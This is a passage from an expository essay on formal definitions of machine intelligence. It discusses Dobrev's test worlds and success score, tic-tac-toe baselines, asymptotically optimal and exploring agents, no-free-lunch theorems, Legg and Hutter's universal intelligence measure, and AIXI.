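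This system starts with the written rules, so it does not discover them in the way World 2 requires. It uses the recorded games to catch mistakes in translating the rules into a program. Tic-tac-toe is also a poor test of the method, since the game appears many times in a language model's training data. The two new games without hidden information are better evidence, and they show that the system can turn unfamiliar written rules into a correct program.

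### Working out the rules during play

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a suite of unfamiliar puzzles on a coloured grid, come without written rules or a stated goal. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a system that writes a model of each game while it plays. A language model acts as the player. It can write the game model in Python itself or delegate the work to a second language model, the builder, but only the player can make moves.

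The system treats each level of a game as a Moore machine, which combines a rule for how hidden states change with a rule for what the observer sees, like Dobrev's functions World and View. Every Tycho model must include a function that constructs the starting state from the first picture, one that computes the next state after an action, one that draws the picture for a state, and one that determines whether the level is still going, complete or lost. The drawn picture may leave squares blank where the model has no basis for a prediction.

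A model like this can carry hidden state forward from one turn to the next. One game limits the number of moves and shows what remains as a bar of 64 cells. The limit is hidden, and the bar is rounded to whole cells. If one cell disappears after the first move, the limit could be from 43 to 127 moves. If two more disappear after the second, it must be between 43 and 51. Someone who looked only at the latest picture would lose this information.

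To test a model, the system replays the recorded game from the start of the level and compares each picture the model predicts with the real one. If any differ, the model is wrong, and the player or builder can repair it. If they all match, a planner can use the model to search for a sequence of actions that completes the level. The player then carries out the plan one action at a time and abandons it if the real picture differs from the predicted one.

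Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using models on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in all. All four used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model. The maximum score is 100, and scoring rewards completing levels in few actions compared with people.

| Who maintains the model | Score | Levels completed | Predictions accepted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | – | $5,660 |
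| The player | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| The builder, when the player asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| The builder, after every failed test | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | $8,030 |

The most accurate models did not lead to the best play. Automatic repair raised the share of accepted predictions from 16 to 88 percent but lowered the score by more than five points. One likely reason is the effort spent on repairs. The builder ran 1,192 times under automatic repair, compared with 147 times when the player decided on repairs. Automatic repair left seven games unfinished, five of them because they reached the limit on calls to the language model.

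The comparison has only one run per method, and the differences among the three methods that use models could easily depend on the particular mix of games. The best method's 9.4-point advantage over playing without a model is more secure, but it may not have come from planning ahead in the model. In the best method's run of 10,354 actions, the builder's reports recommended only 68 specific moves, and the player followed 35 of them exactly. Writing the model may have helped the player in other ways, for example by forcing it to state its assumptions.

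Two stronger language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then reached the maximum score of 100 with the same method, completing all 183 levels. Opus 5 took 6,641 actions, 61 percent fewer than the human baselines, at an estimated cost of $2,990. Lehmann and colleagues ran these two only with the builder on request, so it is unclear how much the models of the games contributed to the perfect scores, especially since Opus 4.8 had already scored 79 without any such models.

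Opus 5 averaged about 36 actions per level, while the scaled-down AIXI took half a million actions to learn tic-tac-toe. The games are different, but much of the gap must come from what the language model had learned before it started, including how to program and the concepts of walls, keys, counters and goals. The harness also helped by storing every picture, labelling animations and the ends of levels, checking the models and running the planner. Its designers had used five of the 25 games while developing it. They did not supply the rules or the goal of any game, however, and in that respect Tycho comes closer than the other two systems to what World 2 requires.

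### Whether a good predictor has a model

Dobrev considered a model that predicts every observation to be no worse than a true description, but in practice nobody can check every possible sequence of actions. A program may predict well in the usual situations and fail in others, so its score is not enough to tell whether it has learned the rules.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is connected to the thing in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. By this standard, a program that used the three-in-a-row rule in tic-tac-toe would have some understanding, but one that memorised every position would have none. Understanding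 comes in degrees, and Freeborn argues that neural networks often have a "fractured" kind, whose parts each work in a limited area.

Board games are convenient for studying whether a network that learns to predict moves also learns to represent the board, because researchers always know the board's true state. An early example was Othello-GPT, a neural network trained on lists of Othello moves. Walker and Lyons recount in *Chess-World-Model* (2026) that Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues, both in 2023, found patterns inside such networks that corresponded to the pieces on the board. This was evidence that predicting moves can lead a network to represent a board it has never seen. But Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network can predict well even if the world states recovered from it are inconsistent.

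Walker and Lyons tested directly whether networks could report the state of a game. They trained networks on 10 million human chess games. After every move, a network had to give the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, the castling rights and the other details of the position. An answer counted as exact only if all 75 parts were right. They then tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves, which lead to positions that people rarely reach.

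Performance on human games largely levelled off at about 18 million adjustable parameters, and larger networks performed much alike. On random games of the same length, however, the designs still performed differently at the largest size, about 43 million parameters. Among the small networks, those that update a running internal state after each move did far better than a Transformer, the design behind most language models, which looks back over the whole list of moves.

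The training data included the full position after every move, which helped these networks a great deal. An agent in World 2 never receives this information. The experiment therefore measures whether a network can keep track of a state already defined in its training data, which is easier than discovering what the state consists of.

What a program learns also depends on which games it trains on. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) argues, with tic-tac-toe as a motivating example, that records of expert play mix up the rules of a world with the intentions of the players. If an expert always blocks when the opponent has two in a row, a program that learns from the expert's games has no evidence that any other move is legal in those positions. It could predict expert games perfectly and still be wrong about what happens after a mistake.

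Ghosh's remedy is to have each player follow the expert strategy with probability 1 − σ and otherwise pick a random action unrelated to its intentions. In three small worlds where several agents have to coordinate, the learned models became more accurate as σ increased. When the agents later switched to hostile strategies, the models' errors were up to a hundred times smaller.

The scaled-down AIXI got this kind of variety in training from its own many random moves, and the code experiments got it from five recorded games played by random players. Tom's random replies provide some of it in World 2, but an agent that has found a winning routine will no longer reach many of the boards. An experimenter could check what the agent has learned by making the first few moves of a game at random and then letting it take over.

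## What "coping well" means

A definition that asks a program to cope well needs a way to turn its record of wins and losses into a verdict. In 2004 Dobrev valued a life by counting the good observations in it and subtracting the bad ones. Over an endless life that difference can grow without limit, so in October 2005 Dobrev used a proportion instead:

success = (2 × victories + draws) / (2 × games)

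A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player that wins as often as it loses scores ½, however many games it draws. A program qualifies as artificial intelligence if its average score over a chosen set of worlds is more than 0.7. Dobrev guessed that the best possible program would average about 0.8 and was willing to lower the threshold if even that program fell short of it. In 2018 Dobrev called the 0.7 threshold arbitrary.

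### The threshold in one easy world

Tic-tac-toe shows how much the meaning of 0.7 depends on the world. Suppose the player moves first, sees the whole board and can choose only empty squares, and that both sides choose at random. They could fill the nine squares in 362,880 orders, all equally likely. A program from Williams College goes through every order and stops each game at the first completed line. The first player wins 737/1260 of the games, draws 8/63 and loses 121/420.

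The share of draws is easy to check by hand, with a shortened version of the argument in the NSA's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018). In a draw the board fills up with five crosses and four noughts. There are 126 ways to place the noughts, and only 16 of them leave neither side with three in a row, which gives 16/126, or 8/63. The random player's score is therefore

737/1260 + ½ × 8/63 = 817/1260 ≈ 0.648.

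The best possible score is much higher. *Tic Tac Oh* (2015), a puzzle solution from the trading firm Jane Street, recommends starting in a corner. If the random opponent replies anywhere but the centre, the player can force a win. If it replies in the centre, which happens one time in eight, the player marks a square next to the first cross and threatens to complete a line. The opponent blocks by chance one time in six. The player's next move then blocks the opponent's threat and makes a new one, which the opponent blocks one time in four. The game is a draw only if the opponent makes all three of these replies, so the player wins with probability 1 − (⅛ × ⅙ × ¼) = 191/192 and never loses.

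An even simpler player is worth adding. It always opens in the centre and then plays at random.

| First player, against a random opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 58.5% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 0.648 |
| Centre first, then random moves | 69.3% | 11.4% | 19.3% | 0.750 |
| Best play | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.997 |

A program built on one fact about tic-tac-toe, which after its first move checks the board only for an empty square, clears the threshold comfortably. Even the purely random player would score above 0.7 by luck in about one of every nine 100-game runs. Against a perfect opponent, the best possible result is a draw, which scores 0.5, so every program fails. A score from a single world means little without knowing what random play and best play would score there. Against the random opponent, 0.7 is only about 15 percent of the way from the random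 player's score to the best possible score.

Dobrev meant the threshold for an average over many worlds, where it makes more sense. *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (Dobrev, 2013) gives a score of ½ to a program that moves at random and to one that repeats a single move forever. Tic-tac-toe shows that this isn't true in every world, but it is true on average if every world in the set has a twin that is identical except that victory and loss are swapped. A program that ignores its observations and scores 0.648 in one world scores 0.352 in its twin.

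### Perfect in the long run

Dobrev first applied the formula to endless lives and took the limit of the success score as the number of games grows. If the score never settles, the definition uses the midpoint between its highest and lowest long-run values. For example, if a player wins one game, loses two, wins four, loses eight and so on, the score keeps swinging between about ⅔ and ⅓, so the result is ½.

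Because the score is a limit, no finite number of early games affects it. A program that loses its first billion games and wins all the rest gets a perfect score of 1. Dobrev described several programs, called "trivial decisions", that pass the test by exploiting this.

The simplest program for deterministic worlds of separate games, TD1, plays at random until it wins, then repeats that win forever. If winning is impossible, it keeps playing at random even when it could draw. TD2 instead tries every possible strategy in turn and repeats the first win it finds, or a draw if no strategy wins. Games last at most 1,000 steps, so the number of strategies is finite and the search must end. No program can do better than TD2 in any world of this kind.

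The search can take an impractically long time. Suppose there are eight commands, as in World 2, and only one sequence of 20 commands wins. Trying all of the roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences would take more than 36,000 years at a million games a second. Dobrev's own example was how long a chess player who moves at random would need to beat even a fixed opponent by accident.

Dobrev's next two programs are for worlds that respond at random, where repeating a win does not work. TD3 plays at random for a long time, recording how often each response follows each action, and then plans by averaging over the responses. But nobody can tell in advance how long the random play must last. TD4 instead plans from the start with whatever statistics it has, and occasionally departs from its plan to learn more. If these experiments are rare enough, its long-run score comes within any chosen distance ε of the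 best possible.

Dobrev called ε the program's "courage" and noted that, over an infinite life, a program with less courage comes closer to perfection because it wastes fewer games on experiments. But it also learns more slowly. In World 2, where placing a cross takes about ten steps, the commands can form more than a billion sequences of that length. TD4 would have to try each sequence several times to find out how the world responds.

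Endless lives also undermine the original definition's comparison with a human being. As Dobrev pointed out in 2013, a person eventually dies, and from then on every program does at least as well. The years before death don't affect the limit, so even the most stupid program matches a person. The comparison works only with an imaginary human who never gets tired, bored or ill.

### Counting the time it takes to learn

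Dobrev concluded that TD2 and TD4 were in some sense extremely stupid, and that learning time had to count. The final version of the 2005 definition therefore gives each program a life of 100 games with at most 1,000 steps each. That makes up to 100,000 steps, though the paper mistakenly gives 10,000. There is no separate training period, so losses in the first game count as much as losses in the last.

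How fast a program has to learn depends on how badly it scores before it understands the world. If it loses every game until then and wins every game afterwards, it can lose 29 games out of 100 and still average just over 0.7. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, it could play at random for 85 games, play perfectly for the last 15 and also average just over 0.7.

The chosen lifespan can reverse the ranking of two programs. The scaled-down AIXI of Veness and colleagues needed half a million moves, enough for at least 100,000 full games, to learn tic-tac-toe with the whole board in view. It would do excellently over an endless life, but in a life of 100 games it would learn almost nothing. The 1,000 games that Dobrev allowed in 2018 would also be far too few.

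People are hard to place on this scale. Dobrev gave the tic-tac-toe world to students, and they could not work it out in 45 minutes. Dobrev considered the result unreliable because the panel's coding made the world needlessly obscure and the students had no practice with this type of problem. But it does show that people, like programs, can fail because of a time limit.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

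An infinite life gives a program time to recover from its mistakes, but only if recovery is possible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to a room that gives no reward, and neither room has an exit. In a second world the rooms are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, so if it chooses the left door with probability p, its expected average reward is p in one world and 1 − p in the other. No agent can do well in both worlds, however clever it is or however long it lives.

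Dobrev gave two definitions of such a "fatal error". The first is entering a group of states that the agent can never leave and that give less reward than the states outside. The second is any step that lowers the best success the agent can still achieve over its whole life. The definitions give different results when life is short. If the agent has 100 games to play, a single defeat lowers its best achievable score from 1 to 0.99, which is fatal under the second definition even though the agent is not trapped.

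Dobrev's 2004 definition excluded worlds with fatal errors. The 2005 paper at first kept this restriction by starting every game from the same state, so that no game affected the next. World 2 is safe in a similar way, since the player can always start again after finishing a game. A good score there is therefore no evidence that an agent would be careful in a world where mistakes do lasting harm.

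Dobrev dropped the restriction when making life finite. The Turing machine that runs a world no longer has to clear its tape between games, so a mistake in the first game can spoil all the others. Dobrev argued that the test consists of many worlds, each with a separate life, so a few ruined lives hardly change the average. Dobrev compared this to evolution, where some descendants die of fatal mistakes and others survive.

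Averaging makes the test fair because every candidate faces the same traps, but it doesn't help an agent that has only one life. It also may not distinguish good agents from bad ones. In the pair of worlds with two doors, for example, every agent averages exactly ½. The average rewards caution only if the worlds give some warning before the agent chooses.

### What exploration can guarantee

Theorists have asked whether an agent can at least be guaranteed to play optimally eventually. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare the future reward an agent can expect with the reward the best policy would earn from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every world of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every such world, which allows serious mistakes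 forever as long as they become rare enough.

Both definitions judge an agent only from its current situation, so meeting them is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds. An agent that has walked into the room that gives no reward counts as optimal, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it unavoidable for agents that learn in worlds with traps.

No fixed program can cope well in every computable world. For any computable, deterministic policy, we can build a world that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something the policy would not do, and 0 otherwise. This world is computable because the policy is. An agent that follows the policy never gets a reward there, though any other action would have brought one.

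Strong optimality has a further problem, because the agent has to stop exploring at some point. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Now change the world so that, from then on, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the change. Lattimore and Hutter used this argument to show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, at least if the agent discounts future rewards in a computable way.

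An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it explores less and less but never stops, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built on this idea with an agent called Inq, which considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable worlds, including random ones, as long as it does not become more and more far-sighted. Inq is a mathematical ideal, since it keeps track of every computable world at once.

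An agent that is guaranteed to do well in the limit can still learn slowly. Thompson sampling, which picks a model at random, weighted by current plausibility, and acts on it for a while, is weakly optimal in this sense, unlike AIXI. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared Thompson sampling with an approximation of AIXI in a ten-by-ten maze with one hidden source of reward. The approximation of AIXI started collecting reward much sooner. None of the 50 runs of Thompson sampling found the source within the first 50 steps.

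Exploration also becomes deadly where there are traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a strongly optimal agent must keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps coming up. If it gave up on one after a finite number of attempts, there would be a computable world that fits all its experience but in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever.

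One of those actions may be fatal. If each attempt has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about one in 22,000, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. The agent can survive only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world losing that opportunity would mean a huge loss of ability. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. Both results assume that the true world does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, but the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time end up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

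AIXI may escape because it can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of ½. A second button gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to that time never coming and ¼ to the button giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first button. Suppose the agent tries the second button again at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will never give a reward is now 102 in 103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. A sensible agent stops there, even though it may be missing a reward of 1 at every later step. Cohen and colleagues considered this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

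Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to choose an action when it expects to learn a lot, and does so less often as it learns. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert. The standard is then a particular person's policy instead of the best possible one, which is close to Dobrev's original "not worse than a human". But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor's judgment about danger, and an agent placed in an arbitrary world can't be given a mentor who already knows that world.

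### Discounting or a fixed life

All these results depend on how the agent weighs early rewards against late ones. An endless life can bring an infinite total reward, so theorists usually discount the future. In the most common scheme, geometric discounting, a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, where γ is a number below 1. Dobrev instead fixes the length of the agent's life and gives every game within it the same weight.

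Dobrev objected that discounting gives the most weight to the beginning of life, when the agent has not learned anything yet. People don't judge adults by how they behaved as babies. Dobrev also pointed out in 2013 that γ is a parameter just like the length of a life, so discounting does not make the definition less arbitrary.

The strength of the first objection depends on γ. An agent might earn nothing for 1,000 steps while it learns and the maximum at every step after that. Over a fixed life of 100,000 steps, it gets 99 percent of the available reward. With γ = 0.99 it gets about 0.004 percent, which is clearly a bad measure of what it has learned. But a γ close enough to 1 penalizes a slow start as little as a long fixed life does. With γ = 0.99999, the agent gets 99 percent again.

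Lattimore and Hutter avoid the objection in another way, although they were not replying to Dobrev. They divide the discounted rewards from the present onwards by the total weight still to come, so that an agent's performance is on the same scale at step one million as at step one. They also allow discounts that make an agent look further ahead as it gets older, as people tend to do. For example, if the reward at step k has the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent places half of the remaining weight on the next 1,000 steps when it is at step 1,000, and on the next 2,000 when it is at step 2,000.

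These remedies have drawbacks. Judging an agent only by its performance from some late moment onwards ignores how long it took to learn, so agents like TD2 qualify again. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable worlds. An agent that looks further and further ahead has to run longer and longer experiments, which take up too much of its life.

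A fixed life is also awkward because its end affects how an agent should behave. An experiment in the first game can be useful 99 times, while one in the last game can be useful only within that game. Dobrev accepted this and suggested that it may explain why young people take more risks than old ones. With geometric discounting, an agent discounts the future in the same way at every step, so age alone gives it no reason to stop experimenting.

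Dobrev later returned to infinite lives with a definition that combined the two concerns. It first compares policies by their long-run success, then breaks ties in favour of the policy that gets its rewards sooner. Without the tie-break, a policy could make any number of early mistakes in a world without fatal errors and still count as the best. But Dobrev also introduced a discount factor of ½ to measure how close a program comes to the best policy. This gives the rewards of the first ten steps together nearly as much weight as success over the whole life, so the bed-wetting objection applies to Dobrev's own definition.

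### Where the goal comes from

Each of these scores depends on someone having already decided which observations are good. Dobrev called the rule for comparing lives "the meaning of life" and supplied it in advance, reasoning that a program cannot be expected to cope well without knowing what coping well is. In World 2, the rule consists of the Victory and Loss lamps. If the designer swapped the lamps without telling the player, the score of a player who kept playing perfectly by the old rule would drop from 0.997 to 0.003, even though the board and the opponent would be the same and the player would understand the game as well as before.

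Dobrev did not think people receive a goal in this way. On Dobrev's account, success in evolution is measured by survival and reproduction, but nobody is told this rule. Pain and pleasure are instincts that are only rough guides, and they can mislead, as when a dentist pulls a bad tooth or a child rejects a bitter taste that adults learn to enjoy. An agent in that position would have to work out what to aim for as well as how to achieve it, and World 2 tests only the second.

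## What "an arbitrary world" means

A program's average success depends on which worlds the average includes and how much weight each one gets. If it includes every possible world with equal weight, which may seem the fairest choice, every program has the same average.

### Why equal weights fail

A small guessing game shows why. Each world contains a hidden row of three binary digits. At each step the agent guesses the next digit, gets a point if the guess is right, and then sees the digit. Two agents play in all eight possible worlds, and both start by guessing 0. After that, one agent, the repeater, always guesses the digit it has just seen, and the other, the switcher, always guesses the opposite digit.

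| Hidden digits | Repeater's points | Switcher's points |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both agents average 1.5 points out of 3, the same as an agent that tosses a coin. No agent can average more. Half of the worlds that fit the digits an agent has seen so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so its next guess is right in exactly half of them.

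The argument also works when the world reacts to the agent. One can write such a world as a table that gives a reply, either a reward or nothing, for every possible sequence of actions. Each action makes the sequence longer, so the agent always reaches an entry it has never used. If all tables have equal weight, that entry is a reward in half of the tables that fit the agent's experience, whichever action it chooses.

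Mathematicians call results like this no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known ones, which concern search programs, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A search program looks for the highest or lowest value of a hidden function by checking the points of a finite set one at a time. All search programs that never check a point twice perform equally well when their results are averaged evenly over all possible functions. For example, a program that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that descends. If a program beats random search on some functions, it must do worse on the others. Wolpert and Macready therefore warned against generalising from results on a few sample problems.

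The theorems are correct, but equal weights are a strong assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, gave the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under equal weights, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Dobrev also rejected equal weights in 2013 because they would make an agent's past experience useless. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argued that general intelligence would be futile under equal weights, which contradicts experience. People learn from the past, so the worlds they meet must have some regularity. An average over worlds should give regular worlds more weight, but this argument does not determine how much.

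### Giving simple worlds more weight

The usual answer is to halve a world's weight for every extra binary digit in its shortest program. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, justified weights of this kind by imagining that someone writes the world's program by tossing a coin for each digit. A given ten-digit program then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a given eleven-digit program has a 1 in 2,048 chance. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but worlds with short programs come up more often than worlds with long ones.

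People prefer simple explanations in much the same way. Legg and Hutter gave the example of an intelligence-test question in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. Hardly anyone would consider 58 the better answer. This preference for the simplest explanation that fits is known as Occam's razor.

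Everitt and colleagues proved that with these weights some search programs do better than others, provided that the set of points is large enough. But the advantage is limited, because some simple worlds are hard to search. One example is a lock with 1,024 possible combinations that gives no feedback until it opens. A program for this world needs only about ten binary digits to specify the combination. If all combinations are equally likely, every order of trying them takes 512.5 attempts on average. Because of worlds like this, the average search time grows in proportion to the number of points, even with the simplicity weights.

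A complex world can also be easy. Legg and Hutter described one with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. Their weights depend on how complex a world is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well there.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence*, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

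Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all worlds μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | A world, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| E | The set of all computable worlds whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in binary digits of the shortest program for the world on the reference machine |
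| 2^−K(μ) | The world's weight |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that world |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter restricted E to computable worlds because most other worlds contain little for an agent to learn and have no finite description, so nobody could run them on a computer. Computable worlds can still involve chance, since a program can state the probabilities of a fair coin's tosses even though it can't predict them.

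The limit on rewards keeps an agent's total finite even if it runs forever. Legg and Hutter considered discounting, but each discount factor would have produced a different measure. With a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. They noted that planning five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. So they left the timing of rewards to each world and required only that the total never exceed 1.

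One tic-tac-toe world, for instance, could give a reward of ½ for a win in the first game, ¼ for a win in the second, and so on. An agent that wins every game from the eleventh onwards would receive a total of 1/1,024. Another world could give 1/(n(n + 1)) for a win in game n, where the same agent would receive a total of 1/11. Both worlds belong to E, each with its own weight.

Dobrev objected that in such worlds every mistake is fatal, because an agent can never make up for a reward it has missed. But an agent cannot make up for a lost game in Dobrev's own test of 100 games either. In both cases, an agent that learns from the loss can still collect more of the remaining reward.

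Dobrev also objected that Υ is infinite for every program, because the number of programs grows as fast as their weights shrink. That would be true if every string of binary digits were a program. The two one-digit strings would have a total weight of 2 × ½ = 1, the four two-digit strings 4 × ¼ = 1, and so on for every length. But Legg and Hutter chose a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ add up to 1.

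The weights on such a machine add up to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. To see why, suppose someone tosses a coin for each digit and stops as soon as the digits form a complete program. The probability of getting a particular program of length l is 2^−l. Only one program can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Because V is also at most 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1.

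### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and a real reference machine would need much longer programs. The first world has two buttons, and only the left one gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward if the agent did not press it on the previous step. The third is tic-tac-toe. The specialist program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly but ignores rewards, so it learns nothing from pressing the buttons. The learner starts with no knowledge of any of the three worlds.

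| World | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Changing buttons pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A plain average puts the two agents level at 0.533. The weighted sums are

specialist: 0.5/8 + 0.1/16 + 1.0/1,024 ≈ 0.0697

learner: 0.7/8 + 0.6/16 + 0.3/1,024 ≈ 0.1253.

The learner scores almost twice as much. If it also became perfect at tic-tac-toe, its score would rise by only about half a percent. Improving from 0.70 to 0.71 in the first world would add nearly twice as much.

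Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no program can calculate K for every world. Legg and Hutter could still rank some simple agents by reasoning about them. An agent that keeps a table of which rewards followed each observation and action, and usually picks the action with the best record, should beat an agent that acts at random. It should also beat the chess computer Deep Blue, because almost every world has some regularity that such a table can capture.

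An agent whose table covers the last two steps does better still. Unlike the first table learner, it can connect one press with the next, so it can succeed in the world that rewards changing buttons. Planning one step further ahead helps in a world with a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

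Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would come in this ranking. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some learning programs might score about as well as a human.

### How much one game can count

The formula limits how much any single game can contribute. Suppose that two agents, π₁ and π₂, have the same expected reward in every world except one game μ. If one subtracts one agent's sum from the other's, all the other terms cancel:

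|Υ(π₁) − Υ(π₂)| = 2^−K(μ) × |V(π₁, μ) − V(π₂, μ)| ≤ 2^−K(μ).

The last step holds because V is always between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the description length of tic-tac-toe on a particular reference machine. If it were only 40 binary digits, the size of five typed characters, perfect play and total failure would differ by less than one trillionth. A realistic program has to describe the board, the winning lines, the opponent and the rewards. If that took only 200 digits, the limit would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

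In practice, a skilled player would gain in more than one world, because E contains separate tic-tac-toe worlds with one visible square, with the whole board in view, and with other reward schedules. But each needs a program that contains the rules of the game, and random coin tosses would hardly ever produce those rules, so the combined weight of these worlds is also tiny.

One board game has almost no weight as a member of the class. An agent's performance in it may be much more useful as evidence of how the agent does in other worlds, because agents rarely differ in only one game. An agent that works out a hidden tic-tac-toe world without help probably has abilities that raise its reward in many other worlds, including much simpler ones with far more weight.

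### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Υ can also be interpreted as a lottery. Suppose someone picks a world at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and puts the agent in it without revealing which world it is. The agent's expected reward is then proportional to Υ. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward, so no agent has a higher Υ.

AIXI starts with every world in E and its weight. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each world's weight by the probability that world assigned to what happened, so any world in which it was impossible gets a weight of zero. It then considers all possible future actions and responses, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights.

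The two button worlds from the example have weights of 1/8 and 1/16, so the first is twice as likely as the second. Suppose the first press in the second world is always rewarded, and the agent presses left and gets a reward. Both worlds fit this result, so the odds are still two to one. Pressing left again has a ⅔ probability of reward and pressing right has ⅓, and either press will reveal which world the agent is in. AIXI therefore presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first world and switches buttons on every later step.

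AIXI has the best average, but it does not do best in every world. Legg and Hutter imagined a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for each "Yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" that time. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Describing the trap takes extra digits, so AIXI would normally give it little weight, say "Yes" and be shot. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that a more specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the benchmark's set of tasks becomes broader.

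Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence and do not use the score literally. They also note that AIXI is a learning method, so comparing it with a trained language model is unfair unless AIXI first gets the same training data. Otherwise, the fair comparison is with the method that trained the model. The weights depend on the reference machine too, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with bad weights AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

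The construction does not need a separate reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a function that assigns a value to each whole history, which is close to Dobrev's idea of marking some observations as good. The function has to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value. Dobrev's long-run success score is not continuous, because two lives can agree for a billion games and still score 0 and 1.

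### Dobrev's finite class of worlds

Dobrev's definition of October 2005 replaced the infinite set of worlds with the finite set that Turing machines of size 20 or less can produce. A machine's size is its number of internal states plus an allowance for the random choices in its table. A game is a draw if the machine works for more than 800 internal steps without producing an observation, or if the game goes on for 1,000 turns without a result. Every game therefore ends, and one could in principle calculate a program's exact average, which is impossible with Υ.

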